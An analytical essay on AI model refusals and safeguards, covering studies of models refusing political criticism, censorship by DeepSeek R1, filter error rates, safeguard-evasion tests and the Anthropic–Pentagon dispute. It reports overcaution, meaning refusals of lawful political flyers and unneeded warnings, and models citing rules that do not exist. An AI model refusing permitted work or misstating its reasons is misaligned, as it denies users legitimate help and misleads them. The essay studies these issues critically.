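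Refusals do the most damage when researchers need a model to check someone else's claims. Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses they found don't affect the post-quantum standards. An independent cryptographer who doubts this would want to attack those standards with the strongest model available, but Anthropic's policy forbids that. Mill thought we could rely on human judgment only while "the means of setting it right are kept constantly at hand". Everyone who depends on the standards has to trust the developers and the government if only they have those means.

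Refusing to help with research is different from forbidding it, but the difference shrinks as researchers' alternatives to the model get worse. If a restriction seriously hinders research, the developer can't defend it just by saying that researchers remain free to work without the model. It has to show how much harm the restriction prevents. Such a restriction may still be justified, for example if it prevents an epidemic.

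### Which leaders will models criticize?

The danger of weapons does not give developers a reason to refuse to write a leaflet criticizing a king. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested how ten models respond to requests for political criticism. The Oversight Board is a quasi-independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about posts on its social networks. The study covered five places that actively enforce laws against criticizing the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or hardly enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US).

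In March 2026, the researchers sent each model seven requests about four targets in each place, such as a named leader or the government in general. They repeated every request five times and collected 13,524 answers. All requests were in English and came from an Australian internet address, so the user was outside the countries whose laws punish such criticism.

Two of the seven requests were for criticism: a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. On average, the models refused these requests 14% of the time for permissive places and 34% for restrictive ones. The table shows eight of the ten models.

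| Model | Refused to criticize authorities in permissive places | Refused to criticize authorities in restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (DeepSeek) | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 0% | 0% |
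| Grok 4 Fast (xAI) | 0% | 0% |

Some AI models gave the least help to critics of the governments that punish criticism most. ABC News reported in *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) that this could affect a demonstrator in Brisbane who wants to protest against events in China or Saudi Arabia. The demonstrator can write a flyer without AI, so each refusal does little harm. But other companies build their products on the same few models, so the same refusals may appear in all of them. That matters if Mill was right that the truth has a chance only when every side of a question finds advocates who can get a hearing.

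The Board could not determine why the models behaved this way. It considered biases in the training data, deliberate restrictions by the developers, and side effects of other training. Google's two models differed completely, so a company-wide rule probably does not explain Gemini 3 Pro's refusals.

Taiwan's results also suggest that local law isn't the whole explanation. Criticizing the government is legal there, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests to criticize Taiwanese authorities, compared with 7.5% of requests about the other permissive places. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 82.5% for Taiwan and 47.5% for the others. Models may have learned to treat certain countries as sensitive subjects regardless of their laws. They may also be responding to the danger protesters face, which is greater in most of the restrictive places. With only five places in each group, these explanations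 are hard to separate.

Models often gave misleading reasons for refusing. In one refusal to write a flyer against Turkey's president, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited a rule against protest materials about any political figure in any country, yet it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro mentioned Thailand's laws against insulting the monarchy when it refused to criticize the Thai king. The Board warned that such explanations don't reliably reveal why a model refused. They can also lead a user to argue with the developer about a rule that doesn't exist.

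The results may not match what people experience in ordinary chatbots. The researchers accessed the models through cloud services, turned off the services' additional filters, and told the models to follow the user's instructions exactly. Developers have also released newer models since March.

### Challenged books and censored topics

Models almost never refuse to discuss controversial books. In *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books*, Yu, Knox and Wang (2026) asked six models, including two from China, 17 questions about each of 400 books. Half the books had been challenged, meaning that people had formally asked American schools or libraries to remove or restrict them, and half were similar books with no such record. Only 30 of the 40,800 answers (0.07%) were refusals. The reported difference between the two groups implies that about 27 of these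 concerned challenged books, or about one in 750 answers about those books.

The models did add more warnings to answers about challenged books. The difference ranged from 8.4 percentage points for Claude to 15.3 for Gemini. Part of it is probably justified, since about 65% of the challenged books contained sexual content, compared with about 5% of the others. The question with the largest difference, 19 points, was about why a book had been challenged, and an accurate answer to it has to list the objections.

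It is less clear whether the models exaggerate the sexual content in challenged books. They mentioned such content in 78% to 97% of their answers about these books, more often than the books contained it. But Yu and colleagues counted mentions with a keyword search, which could include answers saying that a book has no sexual content. Unnecessary warnings could discourage a teacher from choosing a book even though the model answers every question about it.

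American library disputes matter little to the Chinese government, so the study doesn't test how models treat subjects that a government wants to suppress. Noels, Bied and colleagues came closer to testing this in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025). They analyzed how 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia described 2,371 political figures, including activists and diplomats, in up to six languages. Of 156,486 answers, 3.3% were refusals.

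Noels and colleagues also looked for silent omissions, such as an answer about Joseph Stalin that leaves out accusations of genocide. They found that models censored mainly to suit the developer's home audience, and that a model usually either refused or omitted facts, rarely both. They counted a missing fact as an omission only if enough of the other models mentioned it, so they could not detect facts that most models left out. All the models they tested are now old.

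When a model refuses to answer, the user at least knows that something is missing. DeepSeek's R1 usually censored answers without refusing. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) collected about 10,030 questions on sensitive Chinese subjects that R1 censored but that three American models did not flag as harmful. R1 openly refused only 2.7% of them. For the rest, it skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock answer favorable to China. For example, when asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, it replied that Taiwan had always belonged to China.

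Because Naseh and colleagues kept only questions that R1 censored, their figures describe the form of the censorship but don't measure how common it is. They also found the censorship in the version of R1 that people download and run themselves, so an open-weight model can still carry its developer's political restrictions. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "Core Socialist Values", so deliberate training is a plausible cause.

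Naseh and colleagues separated political censorship from ordinary safety refusals because a model can refuse questions about sensitive Chinese subjects for either reason. OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused about 83% of an earlier collection of 1,156 such questions, which had seemed suitable for their study. Many of those questions asked for something harmful, regardless of their connection with China.

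American models can also repeat a foreign government's position without anyone intending it. In a study published in *Nature* in May 2026, researchers asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. It answered in English that people don't generally consider China one, but in Chinese that this depends on how you define democracy. According to ABC News, the researchers found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence chatbots, but models learn from text in each language, and governments influence much of that text.

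### The Heartland Institute's complaint

In June 2026, Donald Kendal accused Anthropic in *Claude shows the future* of denying AI to a lawful organization because of its views. Kendal works at the Heartland Institute, an American think tank that disputes mainstream climate science and has held earlier conferences (PBS, *In Shift, Key Climate Denialist Group Heartland Institute Pivots to Policy*). Claude had declined to help with branding for a climate conference website, mentioning the "downstream effect" of the work. Kendal argued that companies that withhold AI tools from groups with unpopular views can tilt markets, speech and politics.

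The complaint concerns one refusal in a chat, not a closed account, so "denied service" would overstate it. No published response from Anthropic or later outcome is known, so the only account comes from a colleague of the person or team Claude refused.

If the account is accurate, the refusal is hard to defend on safety grounds. Branding for a website gives nobody a dangerous ability, and any misleading claims at the conference would come from the speakers. A human designer may turn down a client for political reasons, but serves only a few clients. The same refusal by a widely used model could affect every group with similar views.

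One refusal can't show that Claude generally treats climate skeptics this way, because models often give different answers to the same request. In the Oversight Board's test, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote three of the five flyers against Japan's prime minister and refused the other two. To find out whether Claude discriminates, someone would have to request the same branding many times for conferences on each side of the climate debate and compare the refusal rates.

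### Promises of neutrality

Anthropic aims to train Claude to be "politically even-handed". A spokesperson told The Daily Signal, for its article *AI Claims Political Neutrality*, that the company tests for bias before every launch and that its own and independent tests consistently find balanced answers. After the Trump administration's AI czar accused Anthropic of producing "woke AI", its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly promised that its models have no political bias, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. OpenAI named intellectual freedom as an aim when it revised its Model Spec in 2025. xAI promises to maximize users' control.

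These aims lead to different behavior. When asked whether the president of Turkey has done a good job, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to answer yes or no, while Grok 4 Fast answered "No". Claude avoids taking a side, and Grok does as the user asks. Either approach can count as neutral if the model treats every leader alike. By that standard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did badly on flyers and limericks, and Grok 4 Fast did well.

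The results for opinions are harder to judge. Across all ten models, the refusal rate was 41% for both permissive and restrictive places. But when the models answered, they were more likely to recommend supporting permissive governments. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, usually mentioned human rights when it advised against supporting restrictive governments. Some people would call this bias, and others an accurate judgment of those governments. The models were also less likely to find good reasons to protest against restrictive governments, often because protesting there is dangerous. Since that danger depends on where the user lives, the advice may be sensible for someone in Riyadh but not for someone in Sydney.

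The Oversight Board compared countries, not the American left and right, so its results don't contradict Anthropic's claim of balance in American politics. However, The Future of Free Speech, the think tank that assessed chatbots' content policies in 2024, found that the chatbots refused right-of-center requests more often, The Daily Signal reported. Those findings predate the current models.

In July 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about a different kind of bias, in which companies secretly train models to distort factual answers for ideological reasons. In *Chilling Political Dissent*, Calvert (2026) considers this concern speculative but sees the refusals found by the Oversight Board as a real problem. DeepSeek R1's stock answers suggest that political distortion can also be real, although DeepSeek is a Chinese company.

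The Board wants developers to test for such patterns before release, publish government requests that affect their models' answers, and tell users when a law, a company policy or official pressure causes a refusal. Developers could test with little effort by sending requests that differ only in the leader named, then publish the refusal rates. Accurate notices would be harder to provide, because developers may not know why a model refused, and the model's own explanation could be wrong.

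## Do one company's restrictions prevent harm?

How much harm a restriction prevents depends largely on what people do after a refusal. Someone Claude refuses to help can try another company's chatbot or download an open-weight model.

### A simple model of prevented harm

Suppose that someone who wants to misuse a model would cause harm H with probability p if the model helped. If it refuses, they find equally good help elsewhere with probability q. The refusal then prevents about:

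p × H × (1 − q)

Suppose, as an invented example, that the misuser would have a 1% chance of causing $1 million in damage, so the expected harm is $10,000. A refusal prevents $8,000 of that harm if q is 20%, but only $1,000 if q is 90%.

Some misusers would succeed without any AI, so p should be only the chance of success that the model adds, called its uplift. In the formula, a substitute is also either equally good or useless, but a slightly weaker model may provide most of the help. And q varies from person to person, since a bored teenager may give up after one refusal, while a criminal gang will try other models until it finds one that works. Restrictions therefore probably stop casual misusers more often than the determined ones whom developers fear most.

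A restriction can be worthwhile even when q is high. If H is an epidemic that kills millions of people, preventing even 1% of the expected harm could be worth a lot of inconvenience.

Other developers can change q at any time. In June 2026, while Anthropic was offering Mythos 5 to only a small group, OpenAI made its GPT-5.5-Cyber model more permissive. OpenAI's model outperformed Mythos 5 on important benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* noted that both companies require organizations to register for their strongest cybersecurity models. The change therefore probably did little for anonymous attackers. Developers can also lower q by adopting the same rule. For example, Anthropic's ban on codebreaking prevents more harm if OpenAI's models refuse the same work.

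### How far behind are open-weight models?

Open-weight models limit how long a restriction can keep q low. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates how far the best open-weight model trails closed models by finding the first day that a publicly available closed model had scored as high. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights in November, and it grows daily until someone releases a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

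The gap seems to be wider in computer security. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models from four months before. In a longer simulated attack on a company network, it got as far as a closed model from almost seven months before. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, also found that GLM-5.2's cyber abilities matched those of a closed model released about four months earlier. Barry examined the newer GLM-5.3 for the research group Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

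Two other estimates cover more general abilities. Epoch AI combined many benchmarks into one index, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of the tasks the models can complete.

| Estimate | Abilities compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
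| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | About 3 months for the best model, 6 for the best American one |

It is unclear whether the gap is shrinking. AISI's figures have fallen from the 6 to 10 months it measured in cybersecurity through most of 2025. But Epoch AI's estimate for general ability was about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, according to its *Open-weight models*.

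None of these estimates measures codebreaking or weapons biology specifically, and they compare only publicly available models. Unreleased models found the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in December, so an equally capable open-weight model may take longer to appear than these figures suggest.

Once such a model exists, the cost of using it is unlikely to deter many misusers. AISI calculated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. Developers can do little about misuse after releasing a model's weights, and many don't try to set limits. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that only 21.2% of the 500 most downloaded models came with a use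 policy.

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks in August so that selected security partners could test the model first. The delay showed some restraint, but two weeks is only enough time to fix a few urgent flaws, not to replace old software in a hospital.

### When is a delay worth having?

If other models will catch up anyway, a restriction mainly delays harm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a new method of attack would cause $10 million of damage a month. Delaying it by five months prevents $50 million of damage. If defenders repair every vulnerable system in that time, they prevent all the later damage too, but if the repairs take five years, most of it still happens.

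Anthropic used this reasoning in April 2026 when it released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, through Project Glasswing. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months after the project was announced, Fasano and colleagues considered GLM-5.3 a comparable model that attackers could use freely. Anthropic has an interest in praising its own program and in calling a free competitor dangerous, but the gap of about five months is roughly consistent with those others have measured.

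Software companies often publish a fix in their code before they send it to users, and an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could use such fixes to produce working attacks on all six versions of the Firefox browser released between mid-September and late October. The model failed against Google's Chrome, and both browsers already update every week. A head start in finding flaws therefore helps much less if companies deliver the repairs slowly.

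Encryption takes longer to replace. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to move their most critical systems to post-quantum standards first, and they could do much of that work during a six-month delay. Most organizations will need longer. A ban on codebreaking that delayed an attack by a few months would still help them and their customers, but they might not be safe when the delay ended.

Protecting people against a new virus takes longer than patching software. Delaying access to a capable model still reduces the time in which someone could misuse it, and governments could use the delay to stockpile vaccines or improve their detection of outbreaks. If they don't, the danger when an equally capable open-weight model arrives will be as great as it would have been without the delay.

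### Why a good filter can be wrong most of the time

Filters also wrongly flag harmless sessions, which the formula for prevented harm leaves out. In a hypothetical million sessions, 10 of them harmful, a filter might catch 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flag only 0.1% of the rest. It would then flag 9 harmful sessions and about 1,000 harmless ones. The same problem affects any search for something rare.

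| | Harmful sessions | Harmless sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 10 | 999,990 |
| Flagged | 9 | About 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 1 | About 998,990 |

The filter wrongly flags only one harmless session in 1,000, but there are so many harmless sessions that more than 99% of its flags are wrong. For half of its flags to be right while it still caught nine harmful sessions, it could wrongly flag only nine harmless ones in the whole million, which would require an error rate more than 100 times lower.

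With the earlier figure of $10,000 in expected harm per misuser and a q of 20%, blocking nine misusers prevents $72,000 of harm. If each mistaken block costs a user $20 in lost time, the total cost is about $20,000, so the filter is worthwhile. If q rises to 90%, the same filter prevents only $9,000 of harm at the same cost. A filter that was worth introducing could therefore no longer be worth keeping a year later, even if it works as well as before.

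A low share of flagged sessions doesn't show how many of the flags were right. The filter in the example flags about 0.1% of sessions. Now suppose that 1,000 of the million sessions are harmful, and that another filter catches 900 of them and wrongly flags 109 others. It also flags about 0.1% of sessions, but 89% of its flags are right. Anthropic's estimate for its cryptography safeguards is less than 0.006% of Opus sessions, or fewer than 60 in a million, but the people in those sessions could all be attackers or all be mathematicians.

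### Account bans and threat reports

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, almost eight times as many as in the previous six months. It received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. These totals don't measure how much harm the bans prevented. The reasons for a ban listed in Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* include repeated policy violations, breaches of the terms of service and creating an account from an unsupported location. The published total doesn't separate bans by reason, so the increase could come from more misuse, better detection or more people signing up from countries that Anthropic doesn't serve.

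The appeals don't show the error rate either. Anthropic reversed about one ban for every nine or ten appeals, but the number of appeals was only about 3.5% of the number of bans. Some users who didn't appeal may have deserved their ban, while some innocent users may have opened an account with a competitor instead.

Anthropic's figures are more informative about child sexual abuse, because most of its reports come from matches with known illegal images, which are much stronger evidence than a filter's estimate of what a user intends. In the same six months, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the American clearinghouse for such cases, and 12,614 of them came from matching uploaded files with known images.

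OpenAI's October 2026 threat report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, describes how the company banned accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian propaganda campaign. The Russian campaign had set up a fake research center in Latin America and recruited local people who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) notes that these employees seem to have written much of the center's published material. The campaign's operators also used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents, but losing their accounts would not have closed the center.

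Another Russian campaign promoted a fake think tank in Israel, and OpenAI judged in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) that the campaign had reached relatively small audiences. H in the formula was therefore probably small, so the ban can't have prevented much harm unless the campaign was about to grow. Bans may matter more against fraud, where each message can cost a victim money. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reported in August that OpenAI had banned the accounts of a scam operation in Cambodia and blocked it from registering new ones.

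These cases are good evidence that developers find some serious misuse. They also show that propagandists and criminals used ChatGPT when they could have run an open-weight model, so q isn't 100% for everyone at the start. But a threat report covers only misuse that the developer noticed, often after it had gone on for some time, and a banned group can switch to another model.

### What reviews of safeguards can measure

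Outside reviewers can test how hard a safeguard is to get past. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop exploits, and that they blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models CAISI used for comparison. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, while the same attempts failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic ran that comparison itself, so it is weaker evidence about Claude than an outsider's test would be.

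Skilled and persistent users can evade filters, so a filter that performs well on average may still fail against the most dangerous people. Reviews of these safeguards estimate how often they fail under attack, but not how many real attackers they have stopped or what those attackers did next.

To estimate how much harm was prevented, outsiders would need to know how many flags were correct, how many harmful sessions the filters missed, and what kinds of violation led to bans. Anthropic publishes none of these figures for its biology, cybersecurity and cryptography filters. Its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) includes more about moderation and complaints on some features of its app, because European law requires it. The value of q after a ban is harder to find, since a developer usually can't observe whether someone has moved to a competitor.

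### Can blocking defenders increase the risk?

A filter can do more harm than good if it stops people from fixing flaws. In the invented example, the filter prevents $72,000 of harm when q is 20%. If one of the 1,000 people it wrongly blocks would have fixed a flaw and prevented a $100,000 attack, and can't get equal help elsewhere, the filter raises the total risk.

Defenders benefit from capable models, as the flaws found through Project Glasswing show. Baptista and Chen reported Z.ai's argument that small security teams and developers of open-source software should have such tools too, not just the customers of a few closed-model companies. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that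 systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more.

Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, thinks this is overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, but a hospital can't. In the Firefox experiment, GLM-5.3 produced its attacks before users had the fixes, which supports Papadatos's point about speed. Defenders don't always need the strongest model. Axios pointed out in June that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without Mythos, which reduces the harm from denying them access to it, but also the harm from giving attackers access.

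Nobody has shown whether attackers or defenders gain more overall, and Ament and colleagues explicitly make no claim about it. The case for giving verified defenders early access is stronger than the case for blocking everyone, because defenders can use the delay to fix their systems. Early access helps only defenders who can get verified. Once an equally capable open-weight model is available, attackers can use it regardless of Anthropic's rules, and a small security team that Claude still refuses must either switch to that model too or work with a weaker tool.

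## What happens when a government disagrees with the developer?

If a developer refuses a customer, the customer can usually switch to another model. A government can also punish the developer or restrict the model for everyone. In February 2026, the US government punished Anthropic for keeping two limits on military use of Claude. In June, it imposed a restriction of its own, barring foreign nationals from two models that Anthropic had just released.

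### What the Pentagon asked for

American intelligence and defense agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025, Anthropic signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave the department looser terms than it gave other customers. These terms allowed the military to use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision.

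Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these two limits and couldn't see how the Pentagon used the model. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, had a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the monitor couldn't block anything. Training might still have made the model decline some requests, but otherwise the limits depended on the Pentagon keeping its word.

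Anthropic's ordinary filters had caused problems for a government agency before. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and the court found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result.

In fall 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a new deployment of Claude on the military's AI platform, GenAI.mil. Officials demanded that Anthropic drop all its restrictions and make Claude available to the military and its contractors "for all lawful uses". In January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put a similar clause in all its contracts for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

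Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for the two limits. He argued that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. He defended the limit on surveillance by arguing that AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing law wasn't written for, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

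Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk. Hegseth also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industry for national defense, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. On February 26, Amodei replied that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

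### The sanctions

On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. As worded, his order would have prevented a firm that sells boots to the army from using Claude to write its advertisements.

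The formal designation followed within days. It was the first applied to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). The Pentagon's chief information officer told its departments to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Under Secretary Emil Michael had written the memo justifying the designation on March 2, calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat, and Hegseth signed the designation on March 3. But on March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

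More than 100 business customers asked Anthropic what the measures meant for them, and one partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with a federal agency. Anthropic estimated that the full measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Most of that loss had not yet occurred when a judge suspended the measures on March 26.

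### Why two courts reached opposite results

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9.

| | Case in California | Case in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A procurement provision, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What counts as a risk | An adversary may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | "Any person" may "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work |
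| Ruling | For Anthropic, August 27 | For the Pentagon by two votes to one, September 25 |
| Why the government acted, according to the court | Mainly to punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Next step | Government expected to appeal | Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech. Hegseth had accused the company of arrogance and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael had cited its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" in a memo as a reason for distrust. Lin also found that the government should have given Anthropic a chance to respond before acting, that the Pentagon had shown no sign of considering milder measures, and that the law did not let Hegseth ban contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. She rejected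 Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded the president's constitutional powers.

The government's account of the danger also changed during the case. Michael first claimed that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during a military operation. But a deployed model doesn't change by itself, and Anthropic has no access to alter it or shut it down. The government then argued that Anthropic might deliver a sabotaged new version. But the Pentagon and cloud providers test each version before using it. The government also conceded that Claude posed no more technical risk than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. Lin concluded that the government's only objection specific to Anthropic was that it didn't trust the company.

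The D.C. Circuit appeals court took this remaining risk more seriously. It pointed out that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior with each new version it trains, and that the Pentagon can't keep using models that "remain trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority held that, under the 2018 law, it didn't matter whether Anthropic's motives were good.

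The majority also relied on an incident in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation. News reports in the court record linked the incident to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Michael took the questioning as a sign that Anthropic might stop its software from working. In the California case, however, no one disputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the sanctions that Anthropic did not object to that use of Claude.

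The two courts reviewed somewhat different measures. Lin reviewed the president's order and the ban on contractors' business with Anthropic as well as the designation. A dispute over one contract term can hardly explain why a contractor that sells boots should stop using Claude, so her finding of retaliation is convincing for those broad measures. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the Pentagon's decision to keep Claude out of its own supply chain, and that dispute is a more plausible reason for this decision. The court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law.

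Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" in the 2018 law meant deceptive sabotage, because it appears beside words such as "sabotage". On her reading, it did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". That phrase seems the better description of what Anthropic did, since it had stated its limits openly and offered to leave. The majority's reading would cover almost any supplier that can change its product and disagrees with the Pentagon about how to use it.

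On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026) predicted that it would probably grant the request, because it had reversed rulings that favored the government in three major cases since 2018. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) expected the government to appeal Lin's ruling.

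Until a court rules otherwise, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in September the Pentagon planned to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. Anthropic might not get that business back even if it wins every appeal, because Lin's ruling leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

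### Each side's best argument

The government's position is that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", as Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote in April (CGTN, 2026). Voters can remove a president, and Congress and the courts can limit what the military does, but Anthropic is unelected. If each supplier wrote its own rules, a commander might have to consult several private policies before acting.

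Vague rules would make such a disagreement worse. "Mass surveillance" has no precise definition, so someone has to decide whether searching a million phone records counts. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic had told the Pentagon to call the company for permission if it ever needed an exception. That offered some flexibility, but having to call a supplier for permission would work poorly during an attack.

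Anthropic's best argument is that a company may decline to sell its product for a use it rejects. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told the D.C. Circuit in May that the government can choose not to buy a model that doesn't meet its needs. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. A developer also knows its product's weaknesses better than most buyers do. It can warn the military about them without claiming authority over military decisions, just as an engine maker can warn the air force against flying above a certain altitude.

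The comparison with an engine works for autonomous weapons, where Amodei objected that Claude wasn't reliable enough. That objection would no longer apply if later models passed suitable tests. His objection to surveillance would remain, because a more reliable model would also be better at monitoring people. On surveillance, Anthropic was judging what a democracy should allow. The government could fairly reply that Congress should make that judgment, and Anthropic could fairly respond that Congress hasn't yet done so. An agreement to allow "all lawful uses" offers little protection where the law is out of date, particularly if officials interpret it in secret.

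Both positions can be respected if the two sides stop doing business, because the Pentagon need not accept a supplier's conditions and the supplier need not sell without them. The government's argument is therefore a good reason to end the contract, but not to punish Anthropic for refusing to change it. The argument would be stronger if no other company could do the work, because Anthropic's refusal would then leave the military without that ability. But Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors.

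The Pentagon has parted with an unwilling AI supplier before. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested, Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage. Other companies took over the work, and the government didn't declare Google a security risk.

### What the other developers accepted

Hegseth's January order applies to OpenAI, Google and xAI as well as Anthropic, so a new Pentagon contract with any of them is supposed to allow any lawful use. Hegseth told Amodei that none of the other vendors had raised the same concerns as Anthropic.

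OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The agreement reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. His criticism is weak evidence about how well the layer works, because OpenAI had just won a deal that he had lost. In principle, a technical layer could block a request, while Anthropic's contract relied on the customer's promise. But the layer would protect Americans from surveillance only if it blocked requests that the Pentagon considers lawful, and a customer entitled to every lawful use would have grounds to object.

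Military customers can negotiate their own terms, so developers' published policies do not reliably show what these contracts allow. Developers can also change their policies. After Project Maven, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms, but it withdrew both promises in February 2025.

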